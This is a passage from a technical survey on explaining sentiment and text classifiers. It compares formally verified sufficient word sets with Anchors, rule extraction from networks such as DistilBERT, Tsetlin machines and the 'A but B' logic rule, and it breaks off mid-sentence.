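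Sampling can hide the difference between words that usually produce the label and words that guarantee it. Suppose each free word has a 1% chance of becoming "awful" and is otherwise equally likely to stay or disappear. The precision of {superb} is then about 98.5%, so Anchors would accept it, even though "thin but superb and awful" gets the opposite label.

An abductive explanation need not be the shortest one. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "fun" but not "thin", and the permitted changes include inserting "thin". "Superb" alone is sufficient to guarantee the label. The presence of "fun" together with the absence of "thin" is also sufficient. Both explanations are minimal, in the sense that dropping any part would break the guarantee, but the second has two parts and the first has only one.

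### Optimal robust explanations

The worst case is easy to find in the toy example by choosing the most damaging change for each free word and adding up the results. It is harder to find in a neural network, because the effects of different words interact. The network also receives each word as a vector, called its embedding, which could be replaced by infinitely many other vectors.

In a 2019 definition by Ignatiev and colleagues, the parts of the input that aren't held fixed can change without limit. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues built on this definition in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021), but limited how far the word vectors could move. They argue that with unlimited changes, the only set of words sufficient for the label would usually be the whole text.

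They consider two kinds of limit. One is a ball containing every vector within a distance ε of the word's own vector. The other is the smallest box that holds the vectors of the k nearest words. The embeddings had five dimensions and were trained on the sentiment task, so words with similar sentiment tended to be close together. The box around a word therefore contains plausible substitutes, but also many points that are not the vector of any word.

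An optimal robust explanation is a sufficient set with the lowest total cost, where the user gives each word a cost. If all costs are equal, it is the shortest sufficient set. One of their two algorithms finds it as follows:

1. Choose the smallest set of words that includes at least one word from every list recorded so far. At the start there are no lists, so the set is empty.
2. Hold the chosen words fixed and call a verifier. This is a program that either proves that no permitted change to the other words alters the label, or returns a change that does.
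3. If the verifier finds a proof, stop and return the chosen set.
4. Otherwise, record a list of the words that changed in the counterexample and go back to step 1.

Any sufficient set must include at least one word from each list, since otherwise the same counterexample would still be possible. Computer scientists call a set that meets this condition a hitting set. The algorithm always tries the smallest hitting set, so when the verifier accepts one, no smaller set can be sufficient.

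On the toy review with "awful" allowed as a replacement, the algorithm could start with no words fixed. The verifier changes "superb" to "awful", and the sum drops to −4. The algorithm records the list {superb} and fixes that word. The verifier then changes "fun" to "awful", which gives a sum of −3, and the algorithm records {fun}. The smallest set that contains a word from each list is {superb, fun}. With both words fixed, the verifier proves that the label can't change.

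A counterexample that changed all three words would have been less useful, because it would have shown only that the explanation needs at least one of them. On real networks, La Malfa and colleagues found that the basic algorithm often failed to finish. They sped it up by searching separately for counterexamples that changed few words. For the review "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", this cut the time from 115 seconds to about 10. Another review, which had previously hit a two-hour limit, now took 79 seconds. Their other algorithm looks instead for the largest set of words that can vary freely. It was faster on some reviews and slower on others.

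Both algorithms called existing verifiers, Marabou and Neurify. Marabou was fast on fully connected networks but needed a lot of memory for convolutional ones, which apply the same small filter along the text. Neurify handled those more efficiently.

### How the proofs compared with anchors

La Malfa and colleagues chose 40 texts of up to 100 words from each of three sentiment datasets: SST (sentences from film reviews), Twitter and IMDB. The networks had at most 20,000 parameters, and their accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.89. Explanations of the more accurate networks tended to make sense to a reader, while those of the weaker ones sometimes included words like "film" and "and". The verifier had proved that the words in each explanation were sufficient for the label, and the algorithm had found no sufficient set that scored lower on the measure it was minimizing, so the researchers could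 reasonably attribute the odd words to the classifier.

They also checked whether anchors for SST and Twitter texts could be proved sufficient for the label in the same way. They used boxes built from the 15 nearest words for the fully connected networks and the 25 nearest for the convolutional ones.

| Network and dataset | Average precision of the anchors | Anchors that were sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
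| Fully connected, SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

La Malfa and colleagues had expected better results, because the boxes were small compared with the range of variants that Anchors samples. They add that Anchors was never meant to give this guarantee. The boxes are a harsh test, because a counterexample may use vectors that no word has, which the classifier would never receive from a real text. The table shows that high precision does not imply robustness within the boxes, but not how many of the anchors would fail on actual sentences. For users who want the stronger guarantee, the same algorithms can find the fewest words to add to an anchor to make it sufficient.

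Tests on a larger model support the same conclusion without using artificial vectors. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) ran Anchors on BERT, a transformer they had fine-tuned on IMDB reviews. The anchors contained about 1% of the words on average. They kept the label in 89.1% of cases when random words replaced the rest of the review, but in only 39.6% when a blank mask did. Explanation benchmarks often score sufficiency with a single type of replacement, so their scores depend on which type is used.

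Bassan, Eliav and Gur trained their own networks to produce a sufficient set of words along with each label, but these sets needed far more words. Under masking, the sets covered 29% of the review and kept the label in 98% of cases. Under random replacement, they covered about 50% and kept the label in 96%. These rates come from tests and do not prove that the sets are sufficient.

### When the explanation is the whole review

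The size of a proved explanation depends heavily on the permitted changes. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", La Malfa and colleagues found that the shortest sufficient set of words was already the entire review at ε = 0.1. This proof is valid but explains nothing, because the whole of any text is sufficient for its own label.

At the other extreme, ε is so small that no combination of permitted changes alters the label, and the smallest sufficient set is empty. This shows that the label is stable under those changes, but individual words may still have influenced it. Between these extremes, explanations generally grow as ε or k increases. La Malfa and colleagues preferred the boxes partly because a reader can make some sense of "the 15 nearest words", while few could tell whether 0.1 is a large distance between two words.

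The choice also matters in their test for bias. The user names protected words, such as a film director's name, that should not affect the label. The decision is biased if changing only those words, within the perturbation set, can alter the label. Equivalently, it is biased if every sufficient set includes a protected word. One call to the verifier can check this by letting the protected words vary while all the others stay fixed.

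In "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", one network's label depended on "Derrida" in this sense at ε = 0.05. For another review, which names Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor, La Malfa and colleagues used a box built from the 375 nearest words. A box that large may include vectors very unlike any name, so this result is weaker evidence that the classifier is biased for or against particular people.

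### What a proof costs

Even checking a single set is difficult. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. In practice, the running time rises quickly with the range of changes. One of La Malfa and colleagues' algorithms took about 8 seconds at ε = 0.01 and about 42 minutes at ε = 0.1, although the times varied enormously from text to text.

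Finding a minimal set takes many such checks. The usual procedure starts with all the words in the explanation and tries to free them one by one, calling the verifier once per word. If the proof still succeeds, the word stays free. Otherwise it goes back into the explanation. The result can depend on the order. In the earlier example of a review with "superb" and "fun" but no "thin", trying to free "superb" first leaves "fun and not thin", while starting with "fun" leaves "superb".

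Finding the shortest set is harder still. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that it is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ. In an NP problem, one must decide whether something exists that can be checked quickly, such as a change that flips the label. In the shortest-set problem, one must decide whether a short set exists that preserves the label under every permitted change, and having to cover every change adds a second layer of difficulty. Even guaranteeing a set at most roughly √n times as long as the shortest, where n is the number of inputs, is hard for the same class. These are worst-case results, so a particular review may still be easy. The difficulty also depends on the type of classifier. For a weighted sum like the toy example, checking a set takes one step per word.

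*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) discusses sets that keep the label with at least a given probability. Allowing some exceptions in this way can shorten explanations, but it does not make the shortest ones easier to find. One obstacle is that holding an extra word fixed can lower the probability. In the toy example with deletion only, {fun} has a precision of 3/4, but {thin, fun} has only 1/2, because "thin" can no longer disappear. So even if removing any single word makes a set fail, a smaller subset might still pass. For decision trees, finding a minimal set with a guarantee for every input takes polynomial time, but finding a minimal probabilistic one is NP-hard.

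Bassan, Huang and Katz show that the problem becomes easier for a set of features chosen once for all inputs and judged by its average over a fixed dataset. Adding a feature to such a set never lowers the average. The set would help describe the classifier as a whole, as rule lists do, but it wouldn't explain why a particular review got its label.

### Faster proofs through cautious bounds

Recent methods save time by calculating a range that is certain to contain each output, instead of the exact worst case. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny three-input network. They hold two inputs at their original values and let the third vary between 0 and 1. Passing this range through the network gives a score between 15 and 22 for one class and between 46 and 55 for the other. The ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed inputs are enough to guarantee the label. If they had overlapped,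 the result would have been inconclusive, because the calculated ranges can be wider than the real ones.

One method makes large networks manageable by merging neurons that behave alike and widening the ranges to cover the resulting error. Any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is then provably sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the program restores some of the neurons and tries again. Early explanations may contain unnecessary features, but they shrink as the program restores more neurons.

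Another shortcut is to free many features at once. Testing each one separately is not enough, because two words can each be dispensable alone but not together. In the toy review "superb and fun", deleting either word leaves the label positive, but deleting both brings the sum to 0. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds how much each feature can contribute to changing the label. If the total for a group is too small to change the label, the program can safely free the whole group. *FAME* used this method to compute proved explanations for a ResNet, a much deeper type of network, on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Exact methods could not handle this network. The guarantee of sufficiency is as strong as before, but the explanations may keep features that an exact verifier would have freed, because the bounds are cautious.

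### Transformers

Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose we know only that q and k lie between 0 and 1. Their product is then at most q and at most k. If q = 0.9 and k = 0.2, the product is 0.18, so k gives a tight limit and q a very loose one. An earlier method always used the same one of these two limits, even when the other was tighter. Keeping both limits for every product would be more accurate, but the number of combinations would grow very quickly from layer to layer.

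Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combined the two limits without that explosion. They rewrote the smaller of the two using ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Other researchers had already developed good bounds for ReLU in simpler networks. Liu and colleagues tested their method on ten transformers trained on sentiment data, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, with 140 verification tasks for each. Their bounds were more precise than the earlier method's on most tasks, but took longer to compute.

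In each task, the vectors of some chosen words could move by up to ε while the other words stayed fixed. Liu and colleagues treat this as a test of robustness, but a proof that the label can't change also shows that the fixed words are a sufficient set for that range of movement. A program could therefore explain a transformer's label by letting one more word move at a time and using their verifier to check whether the label still holds. If the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove a true guarantee, the explanation would keep a word it didn't need.

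*BernBRS* (2026) also includes a case study on TinyBERT and film-review sentiment. The method works backwards from a label to a region of inputs that provably receive it, rather than starting from a text and checking which changes leave its label unchanged. To turn such a region into an explanation in words, someone still has to find out which words keep a text inside it.

Liu and colleagues say that transformer verification is still at a very early stage. Their models are small encoders, which read a text and output a score for each label. None of these studies proves sufficiency for a prompted language model with billions of weights, and such a proof would also need a perturbation set that covers changes to the model's instructions.

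### What kind of faithfulness the proof supports

A proof of sufficiency supports the strongest possible claim about prediction within the perturbation set. If {superb, fun} is sufficient, then the rule "if 'superb' and 'fun', then positive" gives the classifier's label on every permitted variant of the review that contains both words. The proof guarantees nothing outside that set. For example, a proof that covers replacing words with their neighbours doesn't cover adding a sentence to the end of the review.

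If the set is also minimal, it gives some evidence about causes. For each word in the set, at least one permitted variant that keeps the set's other words has a different label. But changing that word alone may not change the label. For example, deleting "superb" has no effect on the label if the review also contains "fun" and not "thin". A user who wants to know what would have changed the decision needs a different kind of explanation.

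Proving that a few words were enough for the label doesn't show how the model computed it. The toy program and the one that checks its formula always give the same label, so the same sets of words are sufficient for both. A verifier uses the network's weights only to work out which labels are possible.

A proof about the mechanism has to be about the network's internal parts. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) does this for circuits extracted from transformers, and explicitly not for whole language models. It checks whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a symbolic program on every input in a declared domain. This is still a claim about prediction, though now about predicting the circuit. It also checks whether each connection in the circuit is necessary, given a precise definition of what it means to remove one. This gets closer to the mechanism because it tests connections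 inside the network and doesn't require changing the input.

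## Can a whole classifier be restated as rules?

A proof that certain words were enough for a label covers only one review and its permitted variants. To restate the whole classifier, rules must give the same label as the classifier on every input, as "superb, or (fun and not thin)" does for the toy classifier. In *Explainability via Short Formulas*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2022) define the ideal result as the smallest formula that agrees with the original on every input. They measure size by counting each occurrence of a proposition, an "and", an "or" or a "not". The toy formula has size 6, while a formula that lists the five positive rows of the table has size 35. No smaller formula works, because all three words affect the label and "thin" counts against a positive one, so the formula needs three propositions, two connectives to join them and a "not".

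No one can check such a formula against a neural network on every possible review, so researchers settle for rules that agree with the network on a collection of texts. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from trained models. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's traditional division of these methods into pedagogical ones, which learn rules from the network's inputs and outputs, and decompositional ones, which build rules from its weights and internal activations.

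### Fidelity depends on the texts

Suppose someone summarizes the toy classifier as "positive if 'superb' or 'fun'". The summary matches the classifier on seven of the eight possible inputs and fails only when a review contains "fun" and "thin" but not "superb". In a corpus with no such reviews, the summary's fidelity is 100%, and no test on that corpus could distinguish it from the full formula.

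A useless rule can also have high fidelity when the classifier gives most of a corpus the same label. If the classifier labels 95% of the corpus positive, the rule "always positive" has a fidelity of 95%. Some researchers therefore report a macro-averaged F-score, which is the mean of the F-scores for each label. "Always positive" would score about 97 for the positive label and 0 for the negative one, for an average of about 49.

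### Fitting rules to a network's labels

The simplest pedagogical method is to run the network on many texts, record its labels and train a rule learner to predict them. The learner needs a list of conditions to choose from, and there are far too many possible words and phrases. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, gave a rule learner the most frequent phrases in SST, the collection of sentences from film reviews, but it had not produced a result after several weeks.

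They had more success when they used the network itself to select the phrases, so their method is not purely pedagogical. The network was an LSTM, a type that reads a text one word at a time and was common before transformers. The method works as follows:

1. Compute how much the score of the predicted label would respond to a small change in each number of a word's vector. Multiply these responses by the numbers themselves and add up the results to get the word's importance.
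2. Average the importance of the words in each skipgram, which is a sequence of one to four words that may leave out up to two words in between.
3. Keep the 50 most important skipgrams in each text, then the 5,000 most important overall. Replace each score with one of five grades, from −− (strongly against the predicted label) to ++ (strongly for it), with 0 for a skipgram that is absent.
4. Train a rule learner to predict the network's labels from these grades.

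For the sentiment network, this produced 87 rules. One labels a sentence negative if "too" has the grade ++ and the sentence does not contain a question mark, "one", or "bad" followed by a full stop. It was correct for all 159 training sentences it covered. Another labels a sentence negative if a question mark has the grade ++, and it was correct for 81 of 82.

On new sentences, the rules had a fidelity of 80.2 (macro-averaged F-score), compared with 70.3 for ten rules assembled from Anchors, the sampling method for single decisions. The 87 rules were considerably less accurate than the LSTM, giving the correct sentiment for 71% of the sentences compared with the network's 84.13%.

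The rules also can't be used without the network. To find out whether "too" has the grade ++ in a sentence, someone has to run the network on that sentence and calculate how much "too" contributed to the predicted label. Some of the rules' fidelity may therefore come from information about the prediction that is already in the grades.

Sushil and colleagues also tested the method on artificial medical records labelled with a known rule. Fidelity was between 98 and 100 when the rule learner used the grades, and between 76 and 84 when it used only the presence or absence of phrases. They conclude that the grades make the rules more faithful, but this comparison can't rule out that the grades simply gave the rule learner more information about the network's answer.

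The rules could still reveal a fault. A set of 16 rules had a fidelity of 97.9 to a network that detected sepsis from hospital discharge notes. The first rule labelled a patient septic if the phrase "sepsis major surgical" had the grade ++. The network had learned to detect notes that already named the diagnosis, and a developer who read the rule could remove those mentions and retrain the network.

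### Seven explainers that disagree

Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, chose words for their rules using existing local explainers, which score each word of a text by its influence on the label. They averaged each word's scores over many texts, kept the K highest-scoring words for each class, and added pairs of these words that occurred within five tokens of each other. They then trained a decision tree to predict BERT's labels from the presence or absence of the words and pairs. Each path through the tree became a rule, and the ordered rules formed a logic program that anyone can apply to a new text without running BERT.

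They tried seven explainers on nine datasets, which covered spam, types of question and moral values expressed in tweets. None of these tasks is sentiment or stance classification, but researchers use the same explainers for sentiment. Most pairs of explainers showed little or no correlation in the scores they gave to the same words, even though all seven were supposed to describe the same network. Three explainers that rely on gradients, meaning the network's sensitivity to small changes, agreed moderately or strongly with one another. SHAP and LIME, two popular explainers that both alter the text, showed no correlation with each other. The explainers disagreed even on spam in text messages, an easy task on which BERT had an F-score of 98.71%.

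When Agiollo and colleagues added up the scores instead of averaging them, the explainers appeared to agree strongly, because common words accumulated large totals from many tiny scores. The researchers suggest that the real disagreement may arise because some explainers are unreliable or because each captures a different part of what the network does. Either way, the choice of explainer affects which words can appear in the rules.

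It also affects fidelity, sometimes enormously. The table gives the lowest and highest fidelity over the seven explainers, with K between 50 and 250.

| Texts | Lowest fidelity | Highest fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages (spam or not) | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| YouTube comments (spam or not) | 43.2% | 94.0% |
| Tweets on the Baltimore protests (moral values) | 90.2% | 95.7% |
| Tweets on the 2016 US election (moral values) | 58.9% | 76.8% |
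| Tweets on Hurricane Sandy (moral values) | 38.6% | 62.6% |

For the YouTube comments, the best program used words chosen by LIME, while the worst used words chosen by SHAP and agreed with BERT less often than a coin toss would. The results for text messages look better than they are, because about 87% of the messages are legitimate. A program that labeled every message legitimate would agree with BERT nearly as often, and several of the extracted programs did no better.

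Agiollo and colleagues propose using fidelity to identify the more reliable explainers, and LIME performs well in most of their tests. But any word that helps a tree predict the label raises fidelity, even if the network ignores that word, as with "masterpiece" in the earlier example.

Programs with high fidelity can also be hard to read. For the election tweets, one program had 16 rules with about four conditions each and a fidelity of 67.6%. The program with the highest fidelity, 76.8%, had 369 rules with about 18 conditions each. The rules are ordered, so a reader can rely on the last one only after checking that none of the other 368 applies.

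### Rules made of neurons

Building rules from a network's internal states avoids guessing which words matter. Older decompositional methods worked through the network one layer at a time, expressing each layer's rules in terms of the layer before. Their search grew exponentially, so they were practical only for very small networks. Geng and colleagues' method, NeuroLogic, builds its rules directly from the neurons of any single layer.

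They tested it on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with six layers and about 66 million parameters. It had been fine-tuned to label tweets as expressing anger, joy, optimism or sadness, which is a more detailed version of sentiment classification. For each emotion, NeuroLogic first looks for neurons that tend to be more active on tweets in that class than on the rest. It scores a neuron by its purity at a threshold t:

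Purity(t) = (share of tweets in the class with activation ≥ t) + (share of all other tweets with activation < t)

Suppose there are 10 sad tweets and 30 others. If a neuron reaches the threshold on 8 of the sad tweets and stays below it on 27 of the others, its purity is 8/10 + 27/30 = 1.7. A perfect neuron would score 2. A useless neuron can always score 1, because it reaches a very low threshold on every tweet, which gives 1 + 0. The program tries different thresholds for each neuron and keeps the one that gives the highest purity.

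It then selects the neurons with the highest purity for each emotion, 15 in the main experiment. Each neuron becomes a hidden predicate, a condition that is true when the neuron's activation is at or above its threshold, so every tweet has a pattern of 15 true-or-false values.

The next step turns these patterns into clauses. Geng and colleagues illustrate it with four predicates and five inputs from one class, which produce three different patterns:

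- p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ are all true
- p₁, p₂ and p₃ are true, and p₄ is false
- p₁, p₂ and p₄ are true, and p₃ is false

Each pattern becomes an "and" clause, and joining the clauses with "or" gives a formula in disjunctive normal form. The formula covers every example of the class used to build it, but tweets from other classes may have the same patterns. It may also include predicates that hardly matter. A decision tree therefore learns a shorter set of rules. In the illustration, if p₁ and p₂ were never both true of a tweet from another class, the tree could replace all three clauses with "p₁ and p₂". In the DistilBERT experiment, pruning shortened the clauses from 15 predicates to an average of about four or five.

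The rules still refer only to neurons. To connect them to the text, a step Geng and colleagues call grounding, the program masks one word at a time and checks whether a predicate changes from true to false. If it does, the program links the predicate to that word and to a simple description of the word's position, such as "at the end of the sentence" or "after the verb".

They repeated the whole procedure for each layer. The last column of the table gives the first three different words in the highest-scoring rule for sadness.

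| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Clauses for all four emotions | Words for sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.92% | 240 | the, i, of |
| 2 | 43.70% | 226 | i, user, a |
| 3 | 62.84% | 280 | it, you, so |
| 4 | 66.92% | 245 | sad, in, the |
| 5 | 78.89% | 149 | sad, depression, me |
| 6 | 80.58% | 114 | sad, lost, depression |

The network's own accuracy was 80.59%. From the first layer to the last, the predicates' average purity rose from 1.1 to 1.8. The rules became more accurate, and those for the last two layers also had fewer clauses.

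### What the matching accuracy leaves open

Accuracy alone doesn't show how closely the 114 clauses reproduce the network, because it compares the rules with the correct labels, whereas fidelity compares them with the network's labels. The network was wrong on 19.41% of the test tweets and the rules on 19.42%. If these were completely different tweets, the rules and the network would disagree on 38.83% of the test set and agree on only about 61%. If both made the same mistakes, they could agree on nearly all of it.

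Agreement as low as 61% is unlikely, since the rules use the network's own neurons. Still, equally accurate rules can differ in fidelity. On a dataset of telescope signals, NeuroLogic and an older method, ECLAIRE, both produced rules that were 84.6% accurate, but fidelity was 90.8% for NeuroLogic and 87.4% for ECLAIRE. Across four small benchmarks, none of which used text, NeuroLogic's fidelity was between 90% and 93%. Geng and colleagues don't report fidelity for DistilBERT.

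This omission matters more because of how NeuroLogic selects neurons. Its purity formula, as defined, groups tweets by their true class, which is not always the class the network predicts. Selecting neurons that separate the true classes could produce a new emotion classifier that doesn't copy the network's mistakes. That classifier might be as accurate as the network but explain its errors poorly.

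The rules describe neurons in the sixth and last layer, which already contain most of what the network needs to choose a label. The rules therefore don't explain how the network got from the words to those neurons' activations. The experiment also didn't switch a predicate off inside the network to see whether the label changed, so it doesn't show that the network relies on these particular neurons.

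The version that people can read performed far worse. Geng and colleagues used the words found by grounding to identify sad tweets and got an F-score of 0.499 out of 1. EmoLex, an emotion dictionary, scored 0.297 when any of its sadness words was enough to label a tweet sad. NeuroLogic's word list was therefore better, and it left out distracting EmoLex entries such as "terrorism" and "feeling". An F-score for one emotion can't be compared directly with accuracy on all four, but 0.499 is weak for a supposed translation of rules that matched the network's accuracy. The rules seem to match it mostly because of conditions such as "neuron 298 is above its threshold", which no one has translated into words.

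The toy classifier shows how grounding can lose information. In a review that contains "superb" and "fun" but not "thin", the predicate "the sum is above 0" is true only because of the two words together. Masking "superb" leaves a sum of 2, and masking "fun" leaves a sum of 3. The predicate stays true both times, so the program would link it to neither word. The predicate "fun and not thin" is also true of this review. Masking "fun" makes it false, but the program can't mask "thin" because the word isn't there. It would link the predicate to "fun" alone and lose the exception for "thin".

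Sadness may also be unusually easy to ground. For joy, the words in the last layer included "laughter" and "hilarious", which make sense, but for optimism the top entries were "not", "s" and "user", the placeholder for a username. These words may have affected the neurons, but a reader would learn little from them about why the network called a tweet optimistic.

### Classifiers made of clauses

If extracted rules are so hard to trust, one alternative is to train a classifier that consists of rules from the start. Tsetlin machines, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018, do this with propositional clauses. Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines*, describe the standard design. Each clause is a list of words that must be present and words that must be absent. Half of the clauses for a class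 vote for it when they match a text, and the other half vote against it:

net votes = matching clauses for the class − matching clauses against it

The classifier picks the class with the most net votes. In an example from *Coalesced Multi-Output Tsetlin Machines with Clause Sharing* (2021), one clause votes to call a film review positive because the review contains "good" and "movie", and another does so because the review doesn't contain "bad".

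Four clauses are enough to reproduce the toy classifier. "Superb" and "fun and not thin" vote for a positive label, while "thin and not superb" and "neither superb nor fun" vote against it. A review with "fun" and "thin" matches only the third clause, so the net vote is −1 and the label is negative. A review with "superb" and "thin" matches only the first, so the net vote is +1 and the label is positive. The net vote is above 0 on exactly the five inputs that the toy classifier labels positive. This program computes its label by evaluating the clauses, so they are an explanation of its output by construction.

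A Tsetlin machine learns its clauses from labelled examples. Each clause has two counters for every word. One determines whether the clause requires the word to be present, and the other whether it requires the word to be absent. When a clause matches a text from its own class, training tends to reinforce the conditions that the text satisfies. When it matches a text from another class, training makes the clause more likely to add a condition that the text fails, so that it no longer matches.

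Gao and colleagues compare the accuracy of Tsetlin machines with that of other classifiers on long IMDB reviews and on SST-2, the version of SST with only positive and negative labels.

| Classifier | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, weighted by rarity | 85.30% | 75.50% |
| Standard Tsetlin machine | 90.62% | 75.61% |
| Tsetlin machine guided by a language model | 92.10% | 85.24% |
| BERT | 93.46% | 94.00% |

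The standard Tsetlin machine comes within three percentage points of BERT on long reviews, but on single sentences it is more than 18 points behind and hardly better than a method based on word counts. A long review usually contains several clues to its sentiment, so a classifier can miss one and still find others. The label of a short sentence may depend on a single rare word or on how the words combine, and a Tsetlin machine that records only which words are present has no information about their order.

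Individual clauses are easy to read, but a classifier can have thousands of them. *Using the Tsetlin Machine to Learn Human-Interpretable Rules for High-Accuracy Text Categorization* (2018) reports 89.2% accuracy on IMDB with 10,000 clauses and 5,000 selected features. *The Weighted Tsetlin Machine* (2019) lets some clauses count for more than others and so reached 89.54% with 3,200 clauses per class, slightly better than an unweighted machine with 10,000. The best result in that comparison, 90.25%, still required 25,000 clauses per class. Weights also bring back some of the arithmetic that makes other classifiers hard to follow, since a reader has to know how much each clause counts as well as whether it matches.

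Training methods can improve accuracy without changing how the finished machine votes. *Drop Clause* (2021) raised accuracy on IMDB from 87.2% to 91.27% by leaving out a random 75% of the clauses in each round of training. But the explanation for why the machine labelled a review positive is still a list of matching clauses, which is completely faithful but may be too long for anyone to use. Ciatto and colleagues point out that even models usually considered interpretable become harder to understand as the problem gets more complex.

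The guided version in the table does better on short sentences by using knowledge from a language model. Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for possible reasons behind each label, such as "positive due to plot", and had it write 200 sample texts for each reason. A simplified Tsetlin machine learned which words went with each reason. The researchers then added those words to the real reviews before training the final machine, which doesn't need a language model after training.

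This makes the clauses harder to interpret than they look. For the review "A crazy ride with a twisted ending", preprocessing removed "crazy" and "twisted" because they were rare. The simplified machine then added "plot", "twist", "engaging", "storyline" and "writing". The final machine could use the clause "plot and twist and ending" to label the review positive, although the reviewer never wrote "plot" or "twist". In this clause, "plot" means that the simplified machine associated the review with that word. A reader can trace the label back through both machines, but would be misled by taking the clause as a description of the text.

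Negation also remains difficult. The simplified machine can't use the absence of a word as evidence, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it worse at capturing negation and contrast. In one of their medical examples, the sentence "There was no evidence of immunosuppression" gained the words "immune" and "suppression". A clause that required both words then linked the sentence to immune evasion, in which cancers avoid the body's defences. They count this as a successful correction, but anyone who reads the clause can see that it ignores the word "no". Discovering this in a neural network would have taken further experiments.

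Stance classification would also require the clauses to account for a target. In *Human-Level Interpretable Learning for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Yadav, Jiao and colleagues address a related problem, where sentiment depends on the aspect, such as the food or the service in a restaurant review. They convert the text into present-or-absent features that keep information about the aspect and the words around it, so a clause can treat praise for the food differently from praise for the waiter. This is closer to stance than a single label for the whole review, but a tweet can express a stance towards someone it never mentions, which leaves no words around the target for a clause to use.

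## Do the causes an explanation names really move the label?

A rule can match a classifier's labels and still name the wrong cause, as the rule about "masterpiece" did. To test a named cause, an experimenter therefore has to change it alone and see whether the label changes. The difficulty depends on the kind of cause. If the named cause is a rule of language, such as "the clause after 'but' decides", the experimenter can delete a clause. If it is a state inside the network, the experimenter has to alter the network's numbers while it runs. If it is an opinion, such as "the food was bad", the experimenter has to rewrite the review, because no single word carries the opinion.

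### The clause after "but"

"The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" sounds positive mostly because of its second half. A simple rule for sentences of the form "A but B" is that the whole sentence has the sentiment of B. In 2016, Zhiting Hu and colleagues used two techniques to build this rule into a neural network for film reviews and reported higher accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer, 2018) repeated the experiment and found that only one of the techniques worked.

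The technique that worked is called projection, and it corrects the output of a trained network. The program runs the network on the whole sentence and again on B alone, then shifts the first result towards the second. For each label y:

corrected probability of y ∝ p(y | whole sentence) × e^(C · p(y | B))

The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and C sets how strongly the rule applies. Suppose the network gives the whole sentence a 40% chance of being positive and B an 80% chance. With C = 6, the value used in the experiments, the sentence's corrected chance is about 96%.

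The other technique, distillation, tries to put the rule into the network's weights. During training, the network learns to match both the correct labels and the corrected probabilities that projection computes from its current output. If this succeeds, the finished network should follow the rule without correction.

Training starts from random weights, and the seed that generates them affects the model's accuracy. Krishna and colleagues trained a version without the rule from 100 different seeds and got accuracies from 83.47% to 87.20%. That spread is more than twice the largest gain that Hu and colleagues had reported for either technique alone. Krishna and colleagues then averaged each version over 100 seeds.

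| Version | Accuracy reported in 2016 | Average over 100 seeds | Average on "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87.2% | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| Distillation | 88.8% | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| Projection | 87.9% | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Both | 89.3% | 88.77% | 89.13% |

Averaging removed most of the overall gain from distillation but left the gain from projection intact. Projection raised accuracy by more than nine percentage points on "A but B" sentences, which the rule covers. Its overall gain is only about one point because these sentences make up 11.5% of the test set.

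The difference matters when explaining a label by citing the rule. With projection, "positive because the clause after 'but' is positive" describes a step the program carries out, although the label also depends on the network's prediction for the whole sentence. With distillation, the same explanation would mostly be a rationalisation. Correcting the distilled network's output afterwards raised its accuracy on these sentences from 82.17% to 89.13%, whereas the correction should have made little difference if the network had learned the rule.

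A network can also come to follow the rule without being taught it. Krishna and colleagues replaced the network's fixed word vectors with vectors from ELMo, which depend on the rest of the sentence. With training on whole-sentence labels only, this raised accuracy on "A but B" sentences from 78.69% to 86.51%. Adding projection raised it by less than a percentage point more, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that ELMo learns the rule implicitly. This is good evidence that the rule predicts the network's output, but they didn't alter the clauses or the network's internal states to find out how it reaches that output.

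The rule has exceptions. Nine crowd workers rated each "A but B" sentence in the test set, and some sentences were ambiguous, such as "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Projection lowered accuracy on the sentences where the workers agreed most clearly. So the rule was most useful where people were unsure, and a classifier that always followed it would get some easy sentences wrong.

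### Scoring a logical query

*Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari et al., 2024) introduces SymbXAI, a method that measures how much a logical combination of words, called a query, contributes to a prediction. For example, it can measure how much of a sentence's score depends on "not" and "good" both being present. It can handle any query built from the logical operators AND and NOT, which are enough to express every formula in propositional logic.

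One version of the method works by removing words. Let f(S) be the classifier's score when only the words in the group S remain, with a score of 0 for an empty text. The program first calculates what each group L contributes beyond the contributions of the smaller groups inside it:

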